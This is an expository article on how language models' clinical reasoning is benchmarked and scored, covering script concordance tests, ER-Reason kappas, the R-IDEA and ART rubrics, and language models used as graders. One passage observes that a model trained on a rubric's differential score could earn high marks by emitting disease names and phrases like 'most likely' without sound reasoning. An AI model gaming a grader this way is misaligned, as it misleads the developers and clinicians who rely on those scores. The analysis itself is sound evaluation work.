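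That gap is uncertain. The reported standard deviations are probably standard errors, since credit on single questions varies by far more than 1.3 points. If so, o3's lead of 3.9 points is a little over twice its standard error. Questions about the same patient are not independent, which increases the true uncertainty, but both models answered the same questions, which reduces it.

### Does reasoning make the score worse?

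The o1-preview result surprised McCoy's team. OpenAI had trained the model to reason at length before answering, and it usually beat GPT-4o on medical tests, but on this one it scored about five points lower. PcMED Project interprets the results as suggesting that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible when the medicine is uncertain.

The later results don't fit that explanation well, because o3 is also a reasoning model and it scored highest. Comparisons like these can't settle the question, because models differ in training data, size and much else besides how long they reason.

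In a cleaner experiment, researchers kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. They used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that does not reason at length unless asked. They tested it on MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and on the public part of McCoy's benchmark. In one condition, they prompted the model to work step by step using clinicians' strategies.

| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
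|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Script concordance | 77.7% | 74.7% |

Step-by-step prompting produced a large gain on MedQA but failed to help on the SCT. The fall in the SCT score was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the prompting did harm. GPT-4.1's 77.7% is ten points above o3's score in the ten-model benchmark, but the questions and prompts were different, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the better model.

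With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1 overestimated the effect of new findings and gave more extreme ratings. This could explain the whole three-point fall, even if the model's judgments about the direction of each finding's effect stayed the same. In the earlier example, the panel's most common answer earns 1 point and its neighbour earns 0.5. If the prompt moved 6% of the answers from the most common rating to the extreme rating next to it, the score would fall by three points.

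The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 each question several times and took a majority vote. Under the step-by-step prompt, voting improved the MedQA score but made no meaningful difference to the SCT score. This fits a steady tendency to exaggerate, since voting cancels out random errors but not a consistent bias. The step-by-step prompt also improved the model's calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) on both tests, though calibration remained much poorer on the SCT.

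Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran the public SCT questions and 29 other medical benchmarks on up to 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their overall ranking averages many tests, so it is a poor guide to a model's SCT score. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, have a setting for how much they reason, and turning it up improved results on almost every benchmark. The SCT is not one of the two exceptions the researchers name. They also found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. They attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, which is a good reason not to treat long reasoning as the cause of a wrong answer.

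*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) cites two other studies that each compared one model with and without extended reasoning. On radiology questions with answers in a clinical guideline, GPT-5 got 88.5% right in instant mode and 96.5% in thinking mode. GPT-5.2's ratings of how fit patients were for an anaesthetic exactly matched heart anaesthetists' ratings in 75% of cases in instant mode and 68.8% in thinking mode.

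Reasoning seems to help most when a rule or a fact settles the answer, and less, perhaps not at all, when the answer key comes from other doctors' judgment. A plausible reason is that a model can infer from first principles that a swollen leg favours a clot, but not whether a group of emergency physicians would rate the clot "more likely" or "much more likely".

### Emergency cases, one finding at a time

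The 2026 version of *ER-Reason* changes both the questions and the scoring. Mehandru and colleagues built 194 test cases from the notes of real patients at a large academic hospital. Each case has a list of three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives one new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result, paired with one of the diagnoses. It rates from −2 to +2 how the evidence changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, then reranks the whole list. The cases contain 787 such steps in total.

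Custers complained that examinees forget the rival diagnoses. They can't forget them here, because they see the rivals and must rank them. However, only one diagnosis gets a number at each step, so the ranking provides the only information about the others.

With two physicians and an adjudicator in place of a panel of 15, there are too few votes for aggregate scoring. Mehandru and colleagues instead measure agreement between the model and the physicians' consensus with a weighted kappa, in which larger disagreements count for more:

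$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} |a-b|\, n_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} |a-b|\, e_{ab}}$$

Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of items on which the physicians' answer was $a$ and the model's was $b$, and $e_{ab}$ is the number expected if the model had given the same answers in random order. The penalty for a disagreement is its distance on the scale divided by 4, the largest possible distance. (The 4 cancels out of the fraction.) If the consensus on the swollen leg is +1, a model that answers +2 gets a penalty of 0.25 and one that answers −2 gets 0.75. The researchers calculate kappa at each step of the cases and average the results.

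Under aggregate scoring, a model can earn credit by answering 0 to every item, because it matches any physicians who also chose 0. That model's kappa is exactly 0, however many physicians it matches, because it disagrees with them no less than expected by chance.

The eight models date from December 2024 (Phi-4) to December 2025 (GPT-5.2). The first two columns of figures give kappa for the ratings. The last two give the correlation between the model's final ranking of the diagnoses and the physicians':

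| Model | Ratings, alone | Ratings, with physician's reason | Final ranking, alone | Final ranking, with all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 0.610 | 0.789 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 0.634 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 0.627 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.562 | 0.814 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 0.602 | 0.803 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.762 | 0.601 | 0.796 |
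| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.573 | 0.795 |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.443 | 0.742 |

Except for Phi-4, a small model, the models scored too close together on the ratings to put in order. Extended reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Thinking were statistically indistinguishable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly worse with thinking on the rankings, where its average correlation across all steps was 0.044 lower. Mehandru and colleagues didn't vary how long the models could think, so letting them think longer might have changed this result.

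The step-by-step format also lets mistakes carry over, because each prompt contains the model's previous ranking. GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first in 73.2% of cases at step one and 69.2% at step five, while Phi-4 fell from 68.0% to 43.6%. Only 78 of the cases have five steps, and they may be harder, but the researchers also report a decline within groups of cases of the same length. A label on step five of such a chain therefore partly reflects the model's performance on steps one to four, which using a fresh vignette for every step avoids.

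### Why 0.69 and 52.6% don't compare

Mehandru and colleagues wanted models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. They report that the two physicians gave exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time. The models' kappas of up to 0.69 don't show that they met this standard, because kappa and percent agreement measure different things.

The two physicians' exact agreement of 52.6% doesn't determine their weighted kappa, which also depends on how far apart their answers are when they disagree. If they are always one place apart when they disagree, their average penalty is $0.474 \times 0.25 \approx 0.12$. If both use the five answers equally often, chance would produce an average penalty of 0.4, so their kappa is $1 - 0.12/0.4 \approx 0.70$, which is higher than any single model's. If they are always two places apart when they disagree, their kappa is about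 0.41, which is lower than that of all eight models, including Phi-4.

Each model also had to match the consensus, whereas each physician had to match one colleague, which is harder. If the adjudicator always sided with one of the two physicians, each physician would on average agree with the final key on the 52.6% of items where the two agreed, plus half of the remaining 47.4%, for a total of 76.3%. That figure is inflated because the physicians' own answers went into the key, but it shows how much the score depends on what the answers are compared with.

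The fair test is to calculate the same kappa for every pair of raters: the model and the first physician, the model and the second, and the two physicians. It needs no new data, only the physicians' separate ratings.

For the final rankings, the researchers do report the same statistic for physicians and models. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766. The best model working alone, GPT-5.2, reached 0.634 against the consensus, which should have been easier to match than one physician's ranking. These correlations are better evidence than the kappas that models of late 2025 still trailed emergency physicians at weighing a list of diagnoses.

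### What the physicians' reasons added

The "with reason" columns come from a further experiment, in which the researchers gave each model the evidence along with a physician's one-sentence explanation of what it meant. One explanation was that a fast heart rate is a nonspecific sign that fever or dehydration can also cause. Every model improved. GPT-5.2 Thinking's top diagnosis at the end was right in 88.1% of cases when it had the reasons for every step, up from 70.1% without them.

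Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but were poor at organising it and updating on it. The experiment only partly supports this, because some of the reasons nearly give away the answer. Another of their examples says that pulmonary embolism doesn't typically cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model that reads this can rank pulmonary embolism last without any skill at updating. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may work partly by pointing the model to the diagnosis that matters.

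Their test of medical knowledge doesn't show whether the models lacked knowledge or updated poorly on new evidence, either. They showed each model all the evidence at once and asked for the single most likely diagnosis. Models that knew the medicine but updated poorly should have done better this way, but seven of the eight did worse. GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 61.3% of cases with all the evidence at once and in 69.6% when it worked through the steps. However, in the all-at-once version they told models to reply with only the name of a diagnosis. This left GPT-5.2 and the other non-reasoning models no room to work anything out, so the test probably understates what they knew.

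The gains are another reason to collect a one-sentence explanation with each rating. This experiment didn't test whether a verifier trained on these explanations learns to judge evidence without them.

### Overconfidence or a different use of the scale

McCoy's team examined the models' answer choices as well as their scores. Models favoured what the paper calls "extreme belief shifts" and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. The reasoning models in particular overused strong answers. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports McCoy's view that models overestimate the importance of trivial details, and that some tuning methods meant to make them more helpful have worsened their overconfidence. The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, contrasts the models with good physicians, who recognise when information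 is irrelevant.

The scoring rule can't have caused this pattern, because the models chose their answers before anyone scored them. It does affect how much the pattern costs. Suppose that the panel's most common answer is 0 on 25% of the questions, −1 or +1 on 55%, and −2 or +2 on 20%. As before, the most common answer earns 1 point, an answer one place away 0.5 and an answer two places away 0.1. Some imaginary models would score as follows:

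| Imaginary model | Aggregate score | Agrees with the panel on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always right about direction, but never goes beyond −1 or +1 | 90 | 100% |
| Matches the panel, except that it answers −1 or +1 when the panel says 0 | 87.5 | 75% |
| Always right about direction, but answers −2 or +2 for every change | 72.5 | 100% |
| Answers 0 to everything | 54.5 | 25% |
| Answers −2 or +2 to everything, with the right sign whenever there is one | 50 | 75% |

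The first and third models interpret the evidence equally well, and neither can distinguish a strong finding from a moderate one, but the one that understates scores 17.5 points more. The second model's mistake is arguably worse than the third's, since it treats findings as meaningful in a quarter of the questions where they are not, yet it loses less than half as many points. The last model gets the sign right whenever there is one, but scores lower than a model that ignores the cases.

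These numbers are invented, but the last three rows cover the range in which the real models scored. A reader can't tell from a score of 60% alone whether a model misunderstood the medicine or exaggerated.

The wording of the scale could also lead a model to choose extreme answers, even if its reasoning is sound. Some published guides define +2 as "very likely" and others as "much more likely". If the ten sets used different wordings, a model that always read +2 as "very likely" would choose it for any diagnosis that was already probable.

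Another is that examiners tend to drop questions on which the panel agrees, and that agreement is often at −2 or +2. The remaining questions are partly ones on which this panel happened to give moderate answers. A second panel of equally good doctors would probably give slightly more extreme answers to the same questions. So a model's share of extreme answers should be compared with that of the residents and attendings who took the test but did not help set its answer key.

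*ER-Reason* offers some evidence from a scoring rule that penalizes overstating and understating equally. Under that rule, GPT-5.2's two modes tied, and Claude's differed by 0.01 on the ratings. Neither model showed the large handicap that o1-preview had against GPT-4o. One would expect this if aggregate scoring had produced much of that handicap, but the models are also a year newer and the questions are different, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the scoring rule.

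The *ER-Reason* results also cast doubt on the idea that models in general avoid answering 0. Mehandru and colleagues count how often each model chose a direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 737 times with thinking and 418 times without, and GPT-5.2 did so 323 times with thinking and 354 times without. If these counts are out of all 787 steps, Claude with thinking answered 0 about 6% of the time and GPT-5.2 with thinking about 59%. These percentages are rough because the paper doesn't make the denominator clear. But Claude chose a direction more often with thinking and GPT-5.2 less often, which is hard to explain if reasoning itself causes overconfidence.

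### Rescoring the answers

Three kinds of rescoring would help separate bad judgment from exaggeration. Two need only the existing answers and the panel's votes.

The easiest check is to merge the scale into "less likely", "no change" and "more likely", then score the models and the human groups again. Models would no longer lose points for exaggerating, but they would still lose points for finding meaning in irrelevant details. If the gap between the models and attendings shrinks sharply, the models mostly had the direction right, whereas an unchanged gap would mean that the original scale did not cause it.

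A second method keeps all five points and translates the model's answers to match the doctors' use of the scale. Using half of the questions, an analyst finds which replacement for each point on the scale would earn the model the most credit. For example, the model's +2 might correspond to the doctors' +1. The analyst then applies the translation to the other half. In the imaginary example, the third model's score would rise from 72.5 to 90, because its only fault was the size of its answers. The last model's score would rise from 50 to 77.5 but no further, because no translation can recover which findings it should have called irrelevant. The analyst should also translate the human examinees' answers, since some of them exaggerate too. Because the aggregate rule favours answers near the middle, translating answers towards the middle can raise scores for that reason alone, so the analyst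 should repeat the analysis with weighted kappa or a similar rule.

A third method is to ask the model for the probability of each of the five answers and compare these probabilities with the panel's votes, using the ranked probability score. A model that answers +2 but gives +1 about the same probability would then get credit for that uncertainty. This method requires running the models again.

Neither the abstract of *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* nor PcMED Project's summary of the journal version mentions a rescoring of this kind. It would not be difficult, since McCoy's benchmark is public and Warner and colleagues have released code that runs its questions on new models.

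None of this would show whether the models are overconfident about medicine or only more confident than doctors. The 15 emergency consultants in the study that Wan cites misjudged the strength of most findings whose true strength was known, so a model that disagreed with them might have been right. To find out, a researcher would need findings with published likelihood ratios. The model would state the probability of the diagnosis before and after each finding, and the researcher would calculate the model's likelihood ratio from the two probabilities. If the swollen leg has a true ratio of 1.33 and the model moves from 40% to 84%, it has treated the swelling as about six times stronger evidence than it is, regardless of which answer it would have chosen on the scale.

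## Scoring a written differential diagnosis with a rubric

Unlike a panel question, a written differential diagnosis shows whether a doctor would have thought of pulmonary embolism unprompted, because the doctor is given only information about the patient. The doctor has to state the problem, list the conditions that could explain it, rank them, and give reasons for and against each. Examiners score these answers with rubrics, which they often apply to admission notes, written when a patient enters hospital.

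### From IDEA to R-IDEA

IDEA is a 15-item form for grading medical students' admission notes. The letters stand for the parts of a written diagnosis: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis that commits to the most likely condition, an explanation of that choice, and alternative diagnoses with reasons. Evaluators rate each part on a three-point scale.

The form doesn't describe what each level looks like, so evaluators have to supply their own standards. Among 22 trained raters, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.67. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes, so at 0.29 most of the variation is noise.

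Descriptions of the levels help only if they are easy to apply. Loyola University Chicago uses an adaptation with levels called early, good and excellent. For an excellent diagnosis, the student must give a complete differential, commit to the most likely condition, accurately define the key features of each candidate and compare them with the patient's findings. A rater still has to decide how to score a note that meets only three of these four requirements.

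Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, replaced most of these judgments with things a rater can count. Four physicians in New York read 90 notes by residents and fellows over three rounds, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the scale each time. The result, Revised-IDEA or R-IDEA, has ten points:

| Domain | How a note earns points | Maximum |
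|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and terms that interpret the findings | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1 if the writer only implies the list or its ranking, or names a category such as "cardiac"; 2 if the writer states both outright | 2 |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 1 for one objective finding; 2 for two or more | 2 |
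| Explanation of alternatives | 1 for one objective finding about at least one alternative; 2 for two or more | 2 |

Three of the physicians scored the same 50 notes with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.55 when the panel had used the original form. The improvement is uncertain because the 0.55 comes from only 15 notes (95% interval −0.08 to 0.84) and the physicians who reached 0.84 had helped to write the rubric. A later study, *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. Raters scoring residents' notes in New York and Cincinnati reached 0.83 for the differential at both hospitals, and 0.77 and 0.84 for the explanations.

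In the original R-IDEA study, a score of 6 or more counted as high quality, and 53% of 252 notes reached it. This standard is lenient on reasoning, because a note with a perfect summary and an explicitly ranked list of diagnoses scores 6 without giving a reason for any of them. The average note scored 5.75 points, of which 3.37 came from the summary and only 0.49 from explaining the alternative diagnoses.

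The cut-off also depends on the notes. The team set it with the Hofstee method, in which each physician states the lowest and highest acceptable cut-offs and failure rates, and the final cut-off is a compromise between those opinions and the actual scores. A better set of notes would have produced a higher cut-off from the same opinions. A developer grading language models should therefore set a new cut-off or report the scores without one.

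### Scoring a note about the breathless woman

Suppose a resident writes this:

> A 58-year-old woman, ten days after a knee replacement, became short of breath this morning. It hurts when she breathes in. Differential: pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack. Her leg is swollen and tender and her heart rate is 108, which fits an embolism. Her lungs are clear, which counts against pneumonia. Plan: CT scan of the lung arteries.

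R-IDEA gives it 7 out of 10:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Key risk factors | 1 of 1 | Recent knee replacement |
| Main complaint | 1 of 1 | Short of breath |
| Time course | 1 of 1 | Since this morning |
| Interpretive terms | 0 of 1 | Everyday descriptions only |
| Differential diagnosis | 1 of 2 | Three named diagnoses, but only their order and the reasons imply a ranking |
| Lead diagnosis | 2 of 2 | The leg and the heart rate |
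| Alternatives | 1 of 2 | Clear lungs, but nothing else against pneumonia |

The resident could easily recover two of the lost points by writing "most likely pulmonary embolism" and adding that the patient has no fever. The resident would still have given no reason for or against a heart attack, but the alternatives would earn full marks because the rubric requires an explanation of only one.

The missing summary point is for semantic qualifiers, descriptive terms with an implied opposite, such as "acute" versus "chronic". In *Teaching and Assessing Clinical Reasoning Through Learning Conversations*, Sur, Cohen and colleagues show why teachers value them, using the example of a 72-year-old man whose right knee began to hurt last night and who had a similar attack last year. Restated as an older man with acute, recurrent, severe pain in one large joint, the case points towards gout or a joint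 infection. Gradual, chronic pain in many small joints would suggest rheumatoid arthritis. For the breathless woman, the resident could write "acute breathlessness with pleuritic pain", where "pleuritic" means worse with breathing.

R-IDEA's biggest weakness is that a note can score well and be wrong. The raters couldn't see the patients' full charts, so they judged whether each note showed reasoning, not whether it was accurate. If the resident replaced the remark about clear lungs with "her normal blood pressure rules out a heart attack", the note would still score 7. A note that put pneumonia first because of the low oxygen and painful breathing, and dismissed an embolism because her blood pressure was normal and she wasn't coughing up blood, could score 10. The CT scan doesn't affect the score because R-IDEA doesn't cover the plan.

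Schaye and Miller's team expected supervisors who know the patient to judge accuracy as well. Researchers can easily overlook this when they use the R-IDEA rubric on language models, as they have with o1-preview. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* reports that such use is growing, and argues that these scores don't directly measure how well a diagnosis fits the patient's findings. A developer who uses R-IDEA for labels needs to check the facts separately.

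### Rubrics for presentations and one-sentence summaries

The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Assessment of Reasoning Tool*, or ART, is for trainees who present a case aloud. Teachers rate five domains:

- **Gathering information:** whether the trainee's questions and examination follow from the diagnoses under consideration.
- **Problem representation:** whether the trainee condenses the case into a short synthesis.
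- **Differential diagnosis:** whether the list has an order of priority and includes the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.
- **Testing:** whether the tests are worth doing for the most important diagnoses.
- **Metacognition:** whether the trainee reflects on how habits of thought or emotions may have affected the diagnosis.

ART's levels are minimal, partial and complete, except for metacognition, which has only two levels. ART covers information gathering and testing, which R-IDEA leaves out. ART is meant to structure a feedback conversation, and the original version was published without a figure for agreement between raters. *Teaching Diagnostic Reasoning to Faculty Using an Assessment for Learning Tool* (Cohen, Sur and colleagues, 2020) reports the workshop leaders' observation that teachers needed practice to become familiar with the descriptions of each level.

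A later version, ART-R, is meant for grading. Its developers turned the 15 descriptions of "complete" performance into 15 items, each with a five-point scale. In *Psychometric validation of the reconstructed version of the assessment of reasoning tool* (2021), 152 teachers each watched two videos from a set of 18 and rated the trainees. The items within the domains had high internal consistency, meaning their ratings rose and fell together. This may be because the items measure one skill, or because a teacher forms a general impression and marks every item to match. Agreement between teachers is the more useful figure for labels, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as only fair to good, even with trained examiners.

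Other rubrics grade just the opening summary. The one that Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, used has six criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic qualifiers | Use of terms such as "acute" or "radiating" | 0–2 |
| Transformation | Whether the writer turns raw data into medical concepts | 0–2 |
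| Narrowing | Whether the summary narrows the possible diagnoses | 0–2 |
| Global rating | The rater's overall impression | 0–2 |
| Factual accuracy | Whether the facts match the case | 0–1 |
| Person | Whether the summary identifies the patient | 0–1 |

Including factual accuracy is an improvement on R-IDEA. Qualifiers are harder to score fairly. According to *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning*, a review of research on such assessments, rubrics often rely on a predetermined list of expected terms. A list makes marking faster, but a student may lose the point for using an equally good word that isn't on it.

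Two experts scored the student summaries in Stadler's study. They practised on 25 samples, rated the full set independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Stadler and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before that discussion.

### Which points belong to a step

Scoring a whole chain of reasoning with R-IDEA and labelling each step with the points it adds doesn't work, because the labels depend on the order of the steps. In the six-step chain about the breathless woman, step 3 cites her heart rate and oxygen saturation, which is enough to earn both points for explaining the lead diagnosis. Step 4, on her swollen leg, then adds no points, although it is more informative about a clot and is the step on which doctors disagree. If the model had mentioned the leg first, that step would have earned a point.

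A developer can avoid this by using the rubric's criterion without its cap. Each time the chain connects a finding to a diagnosis, the labeller checks that the patient has the finding and that it counts for or against the diagnosis as stated. The developer can then use the panel's votes to rate how strongly the finding counts. Steps 2, 3 and 4 each get a label this way, no matter how many findings came before.

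Several other criteria make sense only for the complete answer:

| Criterion | Where the label goes | In the six-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| A finding supports or weakens a diagnosis | One step | Steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| A statement is factually accurate | One step | Any step |
| The case summary includes the risk factor, complaint and time course | Usually one or two sentences | Mostly step 1 |
| The differential is explicit and ranked | Whole answer | Steps 1, 2 and 5 together |
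| The reasoning is free of repetition and contradiction | Whole answer, or a pair of steps for a contradiction | All six steps |
| Nothing critical is missing | Whole answer | No step on treatment before the scan |

Ranking is the easiest rubric item to credit in the wrong place. The credit for comparing the leading diagnosis with sensible rivals belongs to the answer as a whole. A labeller might give it to step 5, which names pulmonary embolism as the leading diagnosis, but that sentence would be identical in a chain that had never considered anything else. Step 5 can have its own label for whether embolism is the right leading diagnosis.

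### Using language models as raters

Scoring free text takes far more expert time than counting votes, so developers will want a model to do it. Stadler and colleagues tested this on 122 summaries that medical students wrote in English or German about six simulated patients. Four models scored every summary five times under each of four prompts, which produced 58,560 scores. The models, none of them current, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

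The prompts all contained the rubric and the patient's case. Some also included three scored examples, some ended with an instruction to think step by step, and the fullest version had both, along with explanations of the example scores. The results with that version were:

| Model | Same score as the experts | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 77% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 0.77 |
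| GPT-4o | 67% | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 0.64 |

Getting the same score from a model on repeated runs is weak evidence that the score is right. Given only the rubric and the case, Claude gave identical scores on all five runs but matched the experts just 59% of the time.

The other models were also less repeatable than their intraclass correlations suggest. Those correlations, which were at least 0.88 for every model, describe the average of five runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, GPT-4o's 0.92 with the simplest prompt corresponds to about 0.70 for a single run, which is the relevant figure for a developer who plans to score each answer once.

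Worked examples with explanations helped most where the rubric was vague. Claude's chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.71 on semantic qualifiers and from 0.41 to 0.74 on transformation. Telling the models to think step by step, with no examples, made almost no difference, probably because the researchers had also told them to output only the scores, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing a model how experts justified their scores than for asking it to reason.

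Some of the agreement may not have depended on reading the summaries. Mistral 7B, the least consistent model, had a Gwet's AC1 (the agreement statistic used) of exactly 0.84 on factual accuracy in every run of two different prompts, which suggests that it marked every summary accurate. If the experts had marked 86% of the summaries accurate, doing so would give 0.84. The best score any model achieved on this criterion was 0.88. As with panel questions, a report on an automated rater should include the score that a constant answer would have received.

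It is also unclear whether a third expert would have matched the two experts' final scores more often than Mistral Large did (77%), because there is no figure for how often the two experts initially agreed.

#### Scoring real hospital notes

Schaye and DiTullio's team could compare their models with figures for human agreement, and they worked with harder material. They trained the models on R-IDEA scores for 700 notes by residents from New York University and 450 from the University of Cincinnati, then tested them on 155 and 92 later notes, respectively. They left out the interpretive summary, which they considered too complex for the technology, and merged the two explanation domains into one three-level score.

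The team's language models were small by current standards, with 110 million and 345 million parameters. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen note that has a given score above a randomly chosen note that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

In New York, the best model scored 0.87 at recognising notes that deserved a 0 for the differential and 0.89 for those that deserved a 2. It was almost useless at recognising a 1, scoring 0.57 on the earlier notes, so the researchers gave a 1 to any note that the other two classifiers had not marked as a 0 or a 2. For the explanations, they dropped the three levels and predicted only whether a note deserved full marks, scoring 0.85 in New York and 0.75 in Cincinnati.

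The middle score is probably hard to learn because it covers several different faults. A note gets 1 for its differential if the list is only implied, names a category instead of a disease, or has an unclear ranking. Stadler's models also agreed with experts more often on two-level criteria than on three-level ones, although the uneven spread of scores may explain part of that difference.

In Cincinnati, a simpler program scored the differential better than the language model did. It found the names of diagnoses and words that express priority, then used fixed rules to give a note 0 for fewer than two diagnoses, 2 for two diagnoses with explicit priority, and 1 for anything else. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of notes at each level that it found with the share of its labels for that level that were right, were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80 for the three levels.

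This result supports splitting a graded criterion into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer name at least two specific diseases?" and "Does it say which is most likely?" It also shows that the differential score requires little medical knowledge. If a program can score answers well by looking for disease names and phrases like "most likely", a language model trained on that score can get a high one by producing those names and phrases.

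### A rubric written for AI answers

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo designed their 2026 rubric specifically for language models, drawing on R-IDEA, ART, script concordance tests and key-feature problems as well as AI benchmarks. It has seven domains:

| Domain | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether medical claims are true and claims about the patient have support in the record |
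| Reasoning process | Validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Case summary, differential, choice of tests and causal claims |
| Temporal reasoning | Time limits, trends, order of events and the course of the illness |
| Uncertainty | Expressed confidence, response to new evidence and requests for missing information |
| Clinical safety | Recognising emergencies, avoiding harm and resisting misleading suggestions |
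| Communication | Clarity, fit with the audience and following instructions |

Most items have a written description for each score from 1 to 5. On the item about responding to new evidence, an answer scores 1 if it revises the differential in the wrong direction or ignores an important finding, 2 if it substantially overreacts or underreacts, and 5 if the change reflects both the strength of the evidence and how plausible the diagnosis was beforehand. A model that treated the swollen leg as proof of a clot would probably score 2. Unlike aggregate scoring, the rubric penalises exaggeration as poor reasoning, even if it was the panel's most popular answer.

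Because the rubric doesn't contain the medical answers, someone has to write a key for each case before reading any responses. The key lists the required decisions, the acceptable alternatives and the point at which the model must decide. It should rely only on what the model could have known by that point. A response earns full marks for completeness if it covers the required reasoning or a clinically defensible equivalent, even if it doesn't follow the expert's route.

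Raters flag safety-critical errors separately from the score. The case author lists these errors in advance, along with any time limits, and a rater who finds one records the passage that contains it. If the list includes sending the woman home without a test for embolism, a response that does so might still average 4.5 for its clear and mostly accurate reasoning, but the report would show the flag beside the 4.5. The Canadian examiners instead give no marks for a question if the answer includes a "killer" response. A separate score and flag are more informative for developers, who can see what the model did well and which passage made the answer dangerous. An answer without a flag may still be unsafe, because the case author may not have thought of every hazard.

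Jiang and colleagues also try to avoid counting one mistake several times. If a model's response includes no question about earlier clots, the rater records that omission once, under requests for missing information. The case summary loses marks only for a separate fault, such as stating that the patient has no history of clots when this was never established. The same rule would be useful for step labels, where an early error can make every later step look wrong.

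Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested the rubric's reliability or validity, and they suggest piloting it on 10 to 20 cases with expert ratings before any large-scale use. They think language models could eventually score the first three domains, but they want the models' scores checked against human ratings first. They cite a benchmark in which scores from language models given expert reference answers correlated with human experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87.

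Agreement between raters will probably be lower for the new rubric than for R-IDEA, because R-IDEA raters mostly count things that are visible on the page. With the new rubric, raters must decide whether an omission "materially weakens" a conclusion or whether an inference is merely questionable, and a full scoring sheet requires more than 20 such ratings per answer. These judgments are worth testing because they are closer to what clinicians mean by good reasoning. A pilot could also have the same raters answer yes-or-no versions of each item, to find out whether the five levels add information or only disagreement.

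## When rubrics reward long lists: results from language models

In April 2026, two teams in Boston published nearly opposite verdicts on how well language models reason about patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., *Science*, 2026) concluded that models had surpassed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail et al., *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) concluded that models still lacked the reasoning needed for safe clinical use. Both teams tested OpenAI's o1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. A bigger difference is that Brodeur's team mostly ignored extra items in an answer, while Rao's team failed an answer if it contained even one.

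### Two verdicts

Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments, five on written cases and one on the records of real emergency patients. They gave the written cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and the emergency records to its successor, o1. Both models are now old. Three of the experiments produced these results:

| Test | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a perfect R-IDEA score | 78 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
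| Management cases, median score | 89% | 34% |
| Emergency patients, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| Emergency patients, after the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% and 52.6% |
| Emergency patients, on admission | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

The management cases test decisions about what a doctor should do next, which often have no single right answer. Physicians who could use the internet and reference books scored 34%, those who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. In the emergency experiment, o1 and two internal medicine physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis for 76 patients at three points in their care. The percentages for this experiment show how often the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

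Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, was below 40% on the final diagnosis. On the differential, Rao and colleagues write in their results that it "often" exceeded 80%, but 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for physicians, reports that it did so for every model.

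No physicians took Rao's test, so an 80% failure rate doesn't mean the models did worse than doctors. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores.

### What counted as a right answer

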